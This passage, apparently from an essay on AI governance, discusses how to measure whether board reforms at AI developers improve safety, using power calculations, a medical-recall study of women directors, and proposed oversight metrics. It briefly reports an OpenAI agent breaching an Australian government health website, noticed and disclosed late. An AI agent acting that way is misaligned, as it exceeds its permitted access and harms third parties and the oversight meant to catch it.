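One way to judge a reform is to compare the share of releases the company delayed before and after it. Researchers usually design a statistical test to wrongly report a change in only 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed (the "5% level"). They also usually design it to detect a real change of the expected size, such as a doubling from 10% to 20%, in 80% of comparisons ("80% power").

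A standard formula gives the number of releases needed in each period:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 199

The 0.15 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A developer with 20 releases a year would need about ten years of records from before the reform and ten from after it.

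With only two years of data before and after the reform, or 40 releases in each period, the test would miss a real doubling in the share of delayed releases, from 10% to 20%, about three times in four. The share would have to rise to about 36% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. These figures are optimistic because the formula treats each release as independent, and a single fault can delay several models at once.

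Other things about a developer can change within a few months, and over 20 years almost everything would. Within ten weeks of Paul Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's SSC, the company had announced its outside assessors and California had sued it. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry. If OpenAI delays more models in 2027, the lawsuit may be a bigger reason than Christiano's appointment.

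Commercial pressure could have the opposite effect. OpenAI's new model GPT-6.2 had a disappointing debut, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that in November the company's revenue was nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Competitors' standards also matter. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that it has proposed shared safeguards that developers must meet before they build more capable models. If every developer accepted such rules, delays might increase across the industry, regardless of who sat on each board.

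Comparing a reformed developer with others that kept their old boards would control for some industry-wide changes. But there are few large developers, and their boards keep changing. Anthropic, the most obvious comparison for OpenAI, listed its shares and changed its governance in November 2026.

The number of delays can also be misleading. A stricter board may delay fewer models, because managers fix problems before asking for approval. Managers can also keep delays out of the count by setting later launch dates from the start.

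### What medical recalls can show about boards

Researchers can learn more when they have thousands of safety decisions with reliable dates. In *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (2021), Wowak, Ball and colleagues examined 4,271 recalls by 92 US-listed makers of medical products between 2002 and 2013. They tested whether companies recalled defective products more often, or sooner, after adding women to their boards. The study provides little evidence about appointed directors, but researchers could use its method to study any kind of director.

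The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supplied the recall data. For each recall, the researchers knew when the company first learned of the defect and when it began the recall. Women held 14% of board seats on average, with a range of 0% to 45%. The study compared each company with itself in other years, so lasting differences between companies could not explain the results. It also controlled for sales, the number of products, research spending, past recalls, directors' tenure and independence, and whether one person was both chief executive and chair, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study.

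When a board's share of women was one standard deviation higher, the company began recalls for life-threatening defects, the most serious kind, 16 days sooner. Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?* quotes the paper's figure of 20% for this reduction. Companies also made about 30% more recalls for minor defects, or about three more each over the whole period. Companies can more easily avoid these recalls, so the researchers interpreted the increase as a sign that companies were following the rules more closely.

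Press accounts make the results look simpler than they are. The University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* reports that boards with women announced serious recalls 28 days, or 35%, sooner than all-male boards. But Post, Ketchen and colleagues (2020) write in *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* that a single woman made no difference and that boards needed at least two. In one of the study's additional tests, serious recalls began about 23% sooner with one woman, 45% with two and 62% with three or more. The 23% estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance, but that does not show that one woman has no effect.

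In the additional tests, neither directors' tenure nor the share of independent directors was clearly related to how quickly companies began serious recalls. This is weak evidence that tenure and independence don't matter, because the researchers included both only to isolate the effect of women directors.

Nobody assigned directors to these companies at random, so a company that added women might also have been tightening its quality control, which could have sped up recalls by itself. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching similar companies and checking whether recalls influenced appointments, but these checks can't exclude every hidden change. They also did not observe boardroom discussions. In Lehigh University's *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards*, Post calls it a hypothesis that women directors encourage stricter rule-following. Many companies never had a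 recall of the most serious kind, so the results on those recalls use less than half of the yearly records.

A single AI developer with 20 releases a year would need more than 200 years to produce as many decisions. Several developers could build a useful sample sooner if they recorded incidents the same way, including the dates when staff noticed each problem and when the company acted.

### What to measure instead

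A board can still measure what directors know and do to learn whether a reform is working. It should choose the measures and collect at least a year of baseline figures before the reform begins. Otherwise people can later pick whichever numbers support their side.

To measure how long incidents take to reach the board, the record needs to show when each incident happened, when staff identified it, and when the board heard about it. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health statistics website in June 2026. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on September 10, by email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Measuring from August would hide the delay in noticing the breach. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company contacts those affected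 immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. A board that used this standard would let managers decide when the measurement starts.

The board can count how often directors ask for more evidence and how many of those requests management answers before a release. A rise in requests may mean that directors are paying closer attention, or that the papers they receive have got worse. The minutes should therefore record what each request was for and whether the answer changed the decision.

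Directors may approve a release on condition that engineers repeat a test or add a safeguard. The useful figure is the share of these conditions that someone outside the product team confirms were met before launch. Without that check, a board could impose many conditions that nobody carries out.

If a board never records a vote against management, its members may agree with every decision, or they may be afraid to object. If the first recorded dissents appear soon after the chief executive loses control of board appointments, the reform has probably made directors more willing to object.

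**Staff hours** measure the time that people who report only to the board spend checking safety evidence. Long hours can still produce poor work, but if the figure is zero, directors are relying entirely on what management tells them.

Time to notice is statistically more informative than a count of delays, because each incident gives a number of days instead of a yes or no. Suppose about two-thirds of notice times fall between roughly a third of the typical time and three times the typical time. If the reform halved the typical time, a test with the same 80% power would need about 33 incidents in each period to detect the change, compared with 199 releases for a count of delays. A developer with dozens of incidents a year could have an answer within two years.

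The board should also decide in advance what it will do with the results. At the invented developer, it could resolve that if the typical notice time hasn't halved after 18 months, the foundation will hire its own staff to watch the tests. Marsh would then know the consequences of slow reporting, and the board wouldn't have to argue about the remedy after the next incident.
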